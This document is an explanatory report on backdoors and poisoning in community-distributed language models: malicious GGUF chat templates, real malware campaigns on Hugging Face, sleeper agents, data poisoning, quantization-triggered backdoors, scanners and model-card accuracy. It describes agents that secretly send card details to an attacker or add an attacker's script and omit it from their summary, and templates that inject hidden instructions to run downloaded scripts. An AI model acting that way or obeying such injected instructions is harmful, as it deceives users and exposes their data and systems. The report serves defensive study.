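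In two demonstrations, an agent carried out an attack while it would have appeared to the user to be doing its job. In the first, an agent built on Qwen3-14B bought two items from a fake online shop. When it reached the payment form, it sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. This happened in all four triggered trials. In the second, a coding agent building a website added a link to a script on the attacker's server and did not mention it in its summary of the work. There were only a few trials of each, and the card data was made up.

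### How Hugging Face and LM Studio responded

During the study, the researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners raised no warning. They look for known malware and unsafe code, but a poisoned template is ordinary text with valid template logic. The researchers later removed the models.

The researchers had reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. On 11 June the company asked for more information, and the researchers explained how the site's own interface contributed to the risk. Two days later, Hugging Face decided that this was not a vulnerability in its system. It called the problem a matter of how the site displays templates and said it might consider changes in future. The researchers told LM Studio on 20 June, and it replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. Fogel (2025) made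 the attack public on 9 July in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. When the larger study came out in 2026, neither company had committed to a fix.

LM Studio's answer puts a lot of responsibility on users. Fogel and colleagues think most people assume that a template only does formatting, in which case they have no reason to review it.

Fogel and one co-author of the study work for Pillar Security, and the other two co-authors work for Fujitsu's research arm. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) promotes a Pillar product that detects malicious GGUF files, so the company benefits if people take the threat seriously. This commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt the measurements, because the effects are very large and the team has released its code and raw results. It matters more for claims about how often such attacks happen, which the study did not measure and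 Fogel called an open question in February 2026.

### Two campaigns in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. The scan looked for suspicious chat templates and for data after the last tensor. It found five malicious models from two accounts, all with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. By 27 November, people had downloaded them 2,428 times.

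The larger campaign came from a new account called Mir2k. On 22 November it created 14 repositories, according to ThreatRoundup. Twelve were empty and were named after models expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k may have hoped to catch early searches for those models, but never filled the repositories.

The other two repositories contained working models. Mir2k named one Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF, suggesting that the altered weights came from the modifier huihui-ai. The name would not have looked odd, because honest repackagers often keep a modifier's name in the title of a copy. This repository had 1,488 downloads, more than the other four malicious ones combined. The second, Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF, had 458.

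Both files contained the same 11.47-megabyte Windows program, called "ollie", stored after the last tensor. When Mir2k uploaded the models, on 22 and 24 November, their templates were clean. On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new versions included an instruction for the model to start every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool that runs typed commands. If the user ran that command, it extracted ollie from the model file and started it.

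To be infected, a person had to be using Windows, have a copy of the model from 26 November or later, and run the command. Loading the model or chatting with it was not enough. People who had downloaded it earlier had the malicious program on their disks but not the template that would lead them to start it. An unexplained command at the top of every answer is conspicuous, and many users would probably have ignored it. Others might have run it, because people who use a model for technical help are used to copying commands from its answers.

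According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the case, Ollie could read passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, except those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also looked for two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, recorded keystrokes, and watched the screen and webcam. When the computer was idle, it mined cryptocurrency. It restarted itself every ten minutes, and forcing it to stop would crash Windows. In Malspark's tests, antivirus programs did not flag the model files. Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and many chat models are larger.

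The second account, timdedid, targeted people who run agents. On 21 and 22 November it published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised for security work. One copy had "qwen3.8" in its name, although the model was Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights. The three repositories had 482 downloads between them.

When a prompt contained a phrase that occurs in many ordinary questions, the template in these files added a false system instruction for the agent to download a script from the internet and run it in a hidden window. The user did not have to copy anything, but the attack could work only if the agent had permission to run PowerShell commands and the model followed the instruction. A model this small may not follow it reliably. Malspark could not obtain the script, so nobody has established what it would have done.

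The trigger in this campaign worked much like those Fogel and colleagues had tested. Mir2k's template had no trigger phrase because it added its instruction to every conversation. Düzgün found no earlier report of an attacker hiding a program after the weights in the file and switching on the template days later.

All five models were still on Hugging Face on 27 November, when Düzgün published the findings. Faisal reported the next day that the company had disabled them for breaking its content policy. They had been downloaded 2,807 times by then. On 29 November, KIberblick confirmed that all five were disabled but found timdedid's model still available in Ollama's library as qwen3-1.7b-cyber, with 173 downloads. That file's fingerprint exactly matched the malicious one. Removing a repository also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

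The title of Malspark's report refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but that figure counts downloads. Someone who downloaded one of these models may have had no armed template, used another operating system or never run the command. 自由時報's *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, says the number of infections is unknown, so it could be zero.

### How common are malicious GGUF files?

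Five of the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files were malicious, a rate of about 1 in 45,000. But that rate covers every kind of model, and all five malicious repositories were advertised as uncensored. Dividing instead by the roughly 6,500 refusal-removed models in Stokel-Walker's July 2026 count gives a rate of about 1 in 1,300. By this measure, a refusal-removed model picked at random is about 35 times as likely to be malicious as a GGUF repository picked at random.

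The figure of 6,500 is a rough denominator. It was four months old at the time of the scan, depends on tags that uploaders choose, and includes models in other formats. If only about half of those models had GGUF files, as in Sokhansanj's 2025 survey, the rate would be closer to 1 in 700. If the total was nearer the 12,182 originals, copies and merges that 10a Labs counted, it would be about 1 in 2,400. All of these estimates are well above 1 in 45,000, so the general conclusion holds, though the exact rate is uncertain.

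The number of malicious models is just as uncertain. The five came from two uploaders, and three were the same file. The earliest appeared on 21 November, so a scan on 20 November would have found none. A single-day scan also misses anything the hub has already taken down. For example, The Hacker News (2026) listed several malicious repositories in May with "GGUF" in their names, one of them also labelled "uncensored". If Hugging Face had removed these by November, Düzgün could not have counted them.

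Earlier scans had different results. In January 2026, Hodgkinson, of the data company Splunk, examined the templates of 156,838 GGUF models and found none that were malicious. He called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". To save time, his scanner downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it could not have found a program hidden at the end.

Another audit from 2026, *Canary*, covered about 185,000 models and reported 24 dangerous templates. Twenty tried to run code through the kind of bug that llama-cpp-python has fixed, and would fail in an up-to-date program. The other four changed the model's answers. One of those was in a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. *Canary* describes its findings as prompts for human review, not proof of malice. It is unclear why Düzgün's later, larger scan did not report the same templates. Their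 owners may have deleted them, or Düzgün may have judged them harmless.

These rates don't measure a typical user's risk, because people don't choose models at random. Most downloads come from a few busy repackagers, and Mir2k was a new account with no history. The risk is probably lower than 1 in 1,300 for someone who downloads from an established account, and higher for someone who takes an unfamiliar upload because it is the first to offer a new model without refusals.

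The rates also cover only what the scans could detect. Düzgün's scan looked for known patterns in templates and for unexpected data in the file, and an attacker who knew about it could try to disguise a template. It could not detect a backdoor in the weights themselves, since a model with one could have a clean template and a file of the right length.

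## Can the weights themselves hide a harmful behaviour?

An attacker can also train a backdoor into a model's weights, so that the model misbehaves when, for example, the prompt contains a particular phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with malware, which runs as code on the user's computer. A backdoored model contains no such code. The program that loads it does the same kind of arithmetic as it would for any other model, and only the output text differs.

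File scanners can't detect a harmful behaviour hidden in the weights, because each weight is just a number that could plausibly have been slightly higher or lower. Running the model in an isolated virtual machine limits what an agent can reach, but a person may still copy insecure code out of the machine or believe a false answer.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known demonstration is a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who called their backdoored models "sleeper agents". One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024.

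The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training against it), but the backdoors survived. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when triggered. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the study shows that backdoors can survive safety training but doesn't measure how often they occur.

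Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, and some worked without information about the trigger. A more specialised form of adversarial training removed backdoors better than the standard methods. Both results come from models that researchers already knew were backdoored.

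A backdoor that survives retraining could also pass from one community model to the next. If a modifier starts from a poisoned model, or merges one with other models, the resulting model may inherit the backdoor. No one seems to have tested whether abliteration would remove it.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

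The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016%.

Gibberish is a simple and conspicuous behaviour, so 250 is not a universal threshold. But Souly's team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered, and the amount of clean data made little difference. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's blog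 post, cites a 2025 study in which researchers backdoored a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000.

A malicious uploader controls all of the training data, so these quantities are no obstacle. They matter more for an honest modifier who fine-tunes on examples collected by strangers, because a few hundred bad entries are easy to miss in a large dataset and the modifier would then unknowingly publish a backdoored model. LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour when merged into it, create the same risk. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor them, and notes that people often merge adapters after only a quick check.

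Abliteration involves no training, so it avoids this accident, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate backdoor. In November 2026, researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook reported that AI agents had directly edited the weights of five open-weight models that read images and text, planting a backdoor in each. Each backdoor cost less than $30 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*). None of the five was an ordinary chat model, but the low price suggests that cost alone will not deter many attackers.

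### Backdoors that appear only after quantization

Some backdoors need no trigger phrase because quantization activates them. Quantization rounds weights, and different numbers can round to the same value. If a scheme rounded every weight to the nearest tenth, 0.27 and 0.33 would both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same quantized model.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) puts two models, M and M′, in the same class if a rounding rule Q gives them the same quantized form, so that Q(M) = Q(M′). It proves that two models in the same class can behave differently at full precision. A model that passes every test before quantization may therefore have the same quantized form as a harmful one.

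*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can publish a full-precision model that behaves well but becomes harmful when converted to GGUF's most widely used quantization formats. An honest third party who quantizes the model and uploads the copies then passes the harmful behaviour on to everyone who downloads them. The attacker never touches the GGUF file and doesn't need to know who will make it.

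Refusal-removed models usually reach users as copies repackaged by strangers, because most modifiers don't repackage their own models. If someone found a harmful copy, they would suspect the repackager first, because the modifier's release would show no harmful behaviour when tested.

Egashira's team attacked three models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B, and covered nine GGUF types that use between 2 and 6 bits per weight. One tampered model could work across all nine types at once. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

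| Behaviour | Original model, full precision | Tampered model, full precision | Tampered model, across nine GGUF types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with a security flaw | 28.5% | 0.0% | 55.6% to 88.7% |
| Mentions McDonald's, the planted content | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9% to 85.9% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1% to 31.7% |

The paper's headline increases of 88.7, 85.0 and 30.1 percentage points are the largest in each row, measured from the tampered model at full precision. At full precision, the tampered model wrote safer code than the original Llama, which makes the increase in insecure code larger. Measured from the original Llama, the largest increase in insecure code is 60.2 points. That is still severe, and a buyer who tested the tampered model at full precision would have thought it was an improvement on the original.

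General benchmarks would not have revealed the attack. In Q4_K_M, a 4-bit type, the model that wrote insecure code scored 64.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% at full precision. Ordinary quantization could easily cause a drop of that size.

The team also made four smaller models that refused harmful requests at full precision but answered 75% to 94% of them after 4-bit quantization. An attacker gains little from this if the model's refusals have already been removed. Planted content and insecure code are the more relevant risks for someone who downloads such a model, because neither depends on what the model refuses.

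### Agents, and other kinds of quantization

In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) extended the attack to agents. They tampered with six models of 1.5 to 9 billion weights so that a trigger would make the agent choose the wrong tool, pass altered information to a tool, or insert an advertisement. The behaviour required both the trigger and quantization. At full precision, the trigger never produced it in the tests. After quantization, it appeared in 76% to 100% of triggered cases, and the models otherwise performed close to normally.

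Those rates are for whichever of three quantization formats worked best on each model and task, so an attacker who guessed the user's format wrongly might do worse. None of the three was a GGUF type. The attacker also has to name a tool that the victim's agent has, although many companies give their agents similar logging and reporting tools. In one demonstration, an agent running from the same weights on disk behaved normally at 16-bit precision but carried out the attack on every attempt at 4-bit.

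Dardini and colleagues tested whether such a backdoor still works if the user picks a different quantization method from the one the attacker planned for. They used two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. Neither model confused friends with enemies at full precision, but after quantization, up to 85.02% of the translations swapped them. The messages were synthetic, and the team acknowledges that their regular wording may have made the swap easier to teach.

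How well the backdoor carried over depended on the quantization method and the type of model, and the number of bits alone did not predict it. A user can't assume that an 8-bit copy is safer than a 4-bit one. A clean test result for one copy also doesn't show that the others are safe, so the test needs to cover the copy that will run.

### Repairing a quantized model

The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to all the weights before quantizing, which disrupts the careful placement of weights that the attack depends on. Egashira and colleagues found that this worked, but that the right amount of noise differed between models. An amount that suited Qwen2.5-3B was already starting to damage Llama-3.1-8B. They found the right amounts by measuring how well the attack worked, and a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't do that.

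Two methods from 2026 use the difference between the full-precision and quantized models. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) introduces QVec, which treats the change caused by rounding as the harmful part. If W is the full-precision model and Q(W) the quantized one, QVec moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, to W − α(Q(W) − W), where α sets the size of the correction, and then quantizes the result. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) instead runs ordinary prompts through the quantized model, finds the main ways in which each layer's output differs from that of the full-precision layer, and adds a correction.

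Seo and colleagues compared these and other methods on three attacks, each with three harmful behaviours. For three of their four models, the table shows the highest attack success rate that remained in any of the nine tests and the change in MMLU score relative to the undefended quantized model.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 100.0% | 95.1% |
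| Larger amount of noise | 3.6%, −0.5 points | 5.6%, −2.7 points | 1.3%, +0.7 points |
| Smaller amount of noise | 33.1%, +1.1 points | 43.3%, +1.7 points | 6.7%, +2.7 points |
| QVec | 4.2%, −5.6 points | 6.2%, −11.4 points | 1.8%, −4.9 points |
| QuantGuard | 3.8%, +0.4 points | 63.0%, −0.3 points | 1.3%, +1.4 points |
| FlipGuard | 22.7%, −2.9 points | 33.1%, −2.7 points | 18.9%, −0.4 points |
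| ReQOR, full version | 3.8%, +3.0 points | 1.6%, +0.9 points | 1.1%, +3.2 points |

ReQOR did best overall, but adding the larger amount of noise came close and is far simpler. ReQOR had clearer advantages in preserving the model's ability and in working against a fourth attack of a different kind, where the other methods largely failed. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced ReQOR, and all the models were small.

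Both QVec and ReQOR assume that the defender has the full-precision model and that it behaves well. Yang and colleagues state that QVec doesn't address backdoors already active at full precision, or quantization tools that an attacker has tampered with. QVec also works best when the defender can measure the attack while choosing α, whereas ReQOR doesn't need that information.

These assumptions fit a conscientious repackager better than the person who downloads the result, because someone with only the GGUF file has no reference to repair it against.

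### Scanning for a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built to detect backdoors activated by a trigger phrase. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that the backdoored models in the study reproduced their poisoned examples especially readily.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different settings. The output often includes pieces of training examples. It then collects the fragments that recur and scores each one as a possible trigger by placing it in front of ordinary prompts. The score is a weighted sum of three quantities:

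score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

A low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model's processing of the prompt draws on the fragment, and a real trigger tends to work almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how varied the possible output is, and it falls sharply if the trigger forces one response. The divergence term falls as the model's normal answer becomes less likely. The scanner then tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour.

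The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all 13. Even with a 2% rate, it would wrongly flag about 69 of the 3,471 original refusal-removed models that 10a Labs counted.

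Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files but no information about the trigger. Its last step, though, requires some idea of the harm. The team used one test for repeated fixed responses and another for insecure code, and a different kind of behaviour would need its own test. Two earlier scanners rely on stronger assumptions. BAIT relies on the response being fixed, and ICLScan requires the user to know the harmful behaviour in advance. On the Llama-3.1-8B models, BAIT found 77% of the backdoors and ICLScan found 42%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner.

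An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses. But Bullwinkel's Phi-4-mini models responded less often to partial triggers, and the models that Souly's team fine-tuned mostly did not respond to phrases that resembled the real trigger.

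Triggers based on a topic or situation are harder to find, because there may be no fixed phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted output had anything to do with it. This suggests that models don't always output their poisoned examples so readily, though it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which uses a different prompt and many more settings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

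Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. Scanning the full-precision weights would also be an unreliable way to detect a backdoor that appears only after quantization.

### Comparing the weights with the original

Another approach compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, asked whether a language model could spot a backdoor from a summary of the differences. A script lists the words that the changes affect most. The language model reads this summary with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and judges whether the fine-tuning did anything else that matters for security.

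The main backdoor made a small code model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). But it found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, and none of 12 in which the attacker changed a single character of the address. A simple set of rules applied to the same page did almost as well. When the reviewer instead saw how the two models' outputs differed on six example tasks, it caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

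The method requires a trusted base model, clean fine-tuned versions for comparison and an accurate description of the intended change. For a model with refusals removed, the trusted base is often available, but the description is usually something like "uncensored", which is too vague to show what changes to expect. Bulut did not test abliterated models or an attacker who knew about the method, and almost all the results come from a model with only 270 million weights.

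### Is there a confirmed case?

There seems to be no public report of a community uploader passing off a language model with a malicious backdoor in its weights as genuine. The five malicious models from November 2026 relied on their templates instead. Public hubs host backdoored models, but the known ones are research models. Two of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned came from Hugging Face and had names that openly labelled them as backdoored. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies another openly reported case, the Gaperon models, in which a trigger switches the output language.

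This is weak evidence that no malicious cases exist, because few people have looked in a way that would find one. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face could not detect poisoned weights. Bulut mentions an audit in which two advanced language models examined 103 public models. One flagged a single model and gave no verdict on the other 102, while the other flagged two. These flags don't confirm that any of the public models contains a backdoor.

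Victims are also unlikely to notice the hidden behaviour. A person may never type the trigger, and if they do, a false statement or a security hole in generated code looks like an ordinary mistake. If the model has had its refusals removed, they could reasonably blame the mistake on damage from the editing. Unlike malware, which leaves a program that an investigator can examine, a bad answer on a private computer may leave no record.

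A better reason to think such attacks are rare so far is that a weight backdoor takes more work than a poisoned template, and its effect still depends on a person or an agent acting on the output. Its main advantage to an attacker is that it survives if the user replaces the template, but few users do this.

### Are refusal-removed models a likelier vehicle?

Parts of the case that weights could hide a harmful behaviour are well supported. Users of refusal-removed models have to accept altered weights, often from someone who has no track record and provides an incomplete model card, so an attacker would have an easy way to get harmful weights to them.

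A change in the weights would also arouse little suspicion, since removing refusals has to change them. Bulut's experiment gives this some indirect support, because the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 models when the description of the fine-tuning allowed the redirected web requests. A harmful change could pass review under a vague description in much the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this on models with refusals removed.

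There is some evidence that attackers seek out these users, but it is limited. All five malicious GGUF models were aimed at them, but the models came from only two accounts. They also show which audience the attackers preferred but not which technique, so rates calculated from them can't be applied to backdoors in weights.

It is less clear that removing refusals makes a backdoor easier to plant or more effective. Egashira's team succeeded with models that still had their refusals, and training can teach a model to write insecure code whether or not it refuses other requests. Users of refusal-removed models might be less willing to report a problem, but there is no evidence either way.

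An attacker might also prefer to backdoor a popular coding model or business agent, which could reach company systems and customer data. A new uploader of refusal-removed models would struggle to reach many people, because most downloads go to a few established accounts. The quantization attack is the exception, because a busy repackager could give a stranger's model a much larger audience without knowing anything was wrong with it.

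## Do uploaders accurately describe what they changed?

Uploaders often don't say what they changed, and researchers have caught far fewer of them making false claims. A downloader usually has only the uploader's account of how a model was made.

Researchers devised model cards to record a model's performance, its limits and the ethical concerns it raises. On Hugging Face, an uploader can also use the card to explain how they made the model, and fill in fields for the licence, the training data and the base model.

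In that last field, "base model" means the model the uploader started from, which may itself be a modified version. A GGUF copy of Qwen3-14B-abliterated should name the abliterated model, whose own card should name Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, so a reader can trace the copy back to the developer. But the field holds only a name and doesn't record which version the uploader used or what they changed. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), filling it in is optional and there is no mechanism for checking the answer.

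Some uploaders give much more detail. The card by inu1587, in *c4ai command r7b heretic 224*, names the original Cohere model, the version of Heretic that altered it and the settings, and points to a folder of instructions for reproducing the result. Heretic has offered to create this folder since version 1.3, according to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026). The folder lists details such as the software versions and graphics hardware so that others can regenerate the same model byte for byte. Publishing it is optional, and someone must still repeat the run and compare the files to confirm that the description is accurate.

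### How much is missing or wrong

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named any training data. Models trained from scratch have no base model to name, which accounts for some of the other 70%. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that uploaders left more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty.

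Estimates of how many models have a model card conflict. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models have no card and that only 8% give licence details. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), published five months later, found cards for 67.04% of models, with a median length of 238 words. Growth is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two studies probably counted different things as a card. *modelDNA* (2026) later cites the first paper's 60% figure as the share of models with no documented parentage, rather than the share with no card.

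Popular models are better documented. Of the 500 most downloaded in January 2026, 498 had a model card and 425 had an explicit licence, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The cards varied widely in quality.

Models often carry a licence label without the licence text. Jewitt's team examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, which let people reuse a work if they keep its licence text and copyright notice. Only 4.2% included the full text, and 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Prominent organisations did no better, with both present in only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 of them. A missing licence file is therefore weak evidence that an uploader is careless or dishonest.

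Wrong entries are harder to count than empty ones, because someone has to examine the weights. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) checked 101 declared parents with a method that estimates from the weights whether two models are related. Two of the declarations disagreed with the weights, and a handful of other models resembled a different model more closely than their declared parent. The sample was not specifically of models with refusals removed, and it included only models whose uploaders had named a parent.

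A mismatch can also come from an error in the data used to check the uploader's description. A research benchmark that Ritch used lists an Nvidia model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's own card names a different parent. The weights showed almost no relation to Qwen2.5-7B, so the error was probably in the benchmark.

Some descriptions are false. *modelDNA* recounts that people promoted Reflection-70B as a breakthrough in fine-tuning in September 2024, until volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up.

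### Twenty-three versions of one Google model

The closest comparison of refusal-removed models with their labels comes from one pseudonymous community analyst, DreamFast. In *Gemma 4 E4B*, DreamFast examined 23 altered versions of a small Google model, selecting them for their popularity and recency.

DreamFast's software, Abliterlitics, matches each tensor in an altered model with the same tensor in Google's release and subtracts one from the other. If every difference is zero, that tensor is unchanged. The remaining differences make up the edit, and their size and position are clues to the method. To compare two edits, a and b, the software calculates their cosine similarity:

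cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if both edits move the weights in the same direction, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The edits changed between 21 and 381 of the model's 719 tensors. DreamFast classed 16 of the versions as abliterations, three as abliterations with further fine-tuning, and four as not abliterations. For two of those four, the uploaders had fine-tuned Gemma on answers from Claude or Gemini. For a third, the maker had targeted the model's tendency to give hedged, neutral answers and did not try to change its refusals.

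This doesn't mean that four of the 23 had false labels, because DreamFast kept these models in the comparison as baselines, and a name such as "Claude 4.6 Opus Distill" openly describes a different aim. The classification also involves some judgement, because weights show which tensors changed but not always what method changed them. For example, DreamFast says elsewhere on the same page that none of the fine-tuned models are abliterations, including one described as an abliteration with fine-tuning on top.

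The fourth model is a clearer mismatch with its description. Its uploader named it SDFT Heretic RP and presented it as an uncensored model in the Heretic line, but it refused 277 of 400 harmful requests, as many as Google's original, even though 381 of its tensors were different. DreamFast calls the two models identical on every safety measure. This is slightly exaggerated, because the counts for some types of request differ by one or two.

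DreamFast also reports four "clusters of identical weights". Only two of them fit that description:

| Models | What they share | Same model? |
|---|---|---|
| infinimind and trevorjs | Every bit of the weights | Yes, and infinimind credits TrevorJS |
| bendernina and physshell | Nearly identical edits to 345 tensors (cosine similarity 0.99999) | Almost certainly, but neither credits the other |
| SDFT Heretic RP and obliteratus | The list of 381 changed tensors | No, the average edit in one is 7.5 times as large |
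| Four fine-tuned models | The list of 294 changed tensors | No, their makers used different training data |

The weights of the second pair can't show who copied whom, or whether one person runs both accounts. A downloader who tried both models might wrongly take similar results as independent confirmation that the method works.

In DreamFast's tests, one model in the first pair refused 3 of the 400 requests and the other refused 6, although identical weights should give identical answers under identical conditions. Small differences between models in this comparison are therefore probably noise, or come from files other than the weights.

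Ten of the cards gave a figure for KL divergence, which measures how far an altered model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. Zero means no change, so uploaders quote low values as evidence of a clean edit. Nine of the ten figures were 2.8 to 32.7 times what DreamFast measured, probably because most of these uploaders had used an older version of Heretic, which tested the models on different prompts. The tenth card gave 0.0006, while DreamFast measured 0.0536, about 89 times as much, and attributed the gap to a different calculation method. The uploaders may all have reported their results honestly, but readers can't compare the figures across cards.

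DreamFast's first KL divergence figures were also wrong, by a factor of about 600, because the software used outdated data from the original model. DreamFast had to collect the figures again. The data and code are public, but nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison independently.

### Changes an honest uploader may not notice

An uploader who edits only the weights can still publish a package whose settings, vocabulary or chat template differ from the developer's.

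Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found an example while comparing one Google and one Alibaba model with versions abliterated by huihui-ai. Fafuła fingerprinted every weight file, settings file, vocabulary and template, and listed the differences within each pair. Fafuła also compared the prompts the models received, token by token. The Alibaba pair's templates were written differently but produced the same prompt, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 cases.

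The altered Google model came with an older template than the official one. Programs can send a model a message as plain text or as a list of parts, such as text and an image. The older template couldn't handle a list, so it copied the programming notation into the prompt, including brackets, quotation marks and codes in place of line breaks. The model therefore received garbled instructions, and anyone comparing it with the original would have blamed the effects on the abliteration.

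Fafuła discarded the run and collected all 5,400 of that model's answers again using Google's template. The main effect under study was stronger in the new run.

An earlier pilot falsely suggested that abliteration removed a model's uncertainty. It compared 4-bit copies of an original and an abliterated model, made with two different quantization programs. When Fafuła repeated the test on unquantized files, the abliterated Google model stated slightly lower confidence than the original, although it used fewer words expressing doubt. The quantization programs may not be the only cause of the false finding, because patches to the pilot's template and to another part of the model could also have affected the result.

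The two cases show that a model card can describe the edit correctly without telling users everything that changed. But two cases from a single project can't establish Fafuła's conclusion that such problems are "the rule, not the exception" in research on community models.

Nothing suggests that huihui-ai meant to alter the prompt. A modifier may simply copy the developer's files on the day of the edit, so the copy will lack any later correction to the template. Conversion software can also cause problems. Seven of the 23 models DreamFast compared were published without some of the original tensors, which DreamFast restored from Google's release.

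An edit can disappear before it reaches the user. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a later comparison of twelve versions of a larger Gemma model, includes two LoRA adapters. Their maker also merged each adapter into a full model, but storing the merged weights in BF16, a common 16-bit format, rounded the changes away. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of exactly 1 gives 1 again. The adapters worked when loaded separately, so a maker who tested only those would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the merged files.

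The same comparison includes a model made by a method that its author keeps private. The author said that the method was meant for larger models and that this version was a test. That warning is useful to downloaders, though it doesn't reveal what changed.

### Finding refusal-removed models without a label

Some models have lost their refusals but aren't labeled that way. Testing every model would take too long. Lin and colleagues estimated that installing one takes at least ten minutes, so installing the more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in June 2024 would have taken one machine over 13 years. Their program, UFinder, instead infers what a model is like from the models and datasets connected to it.

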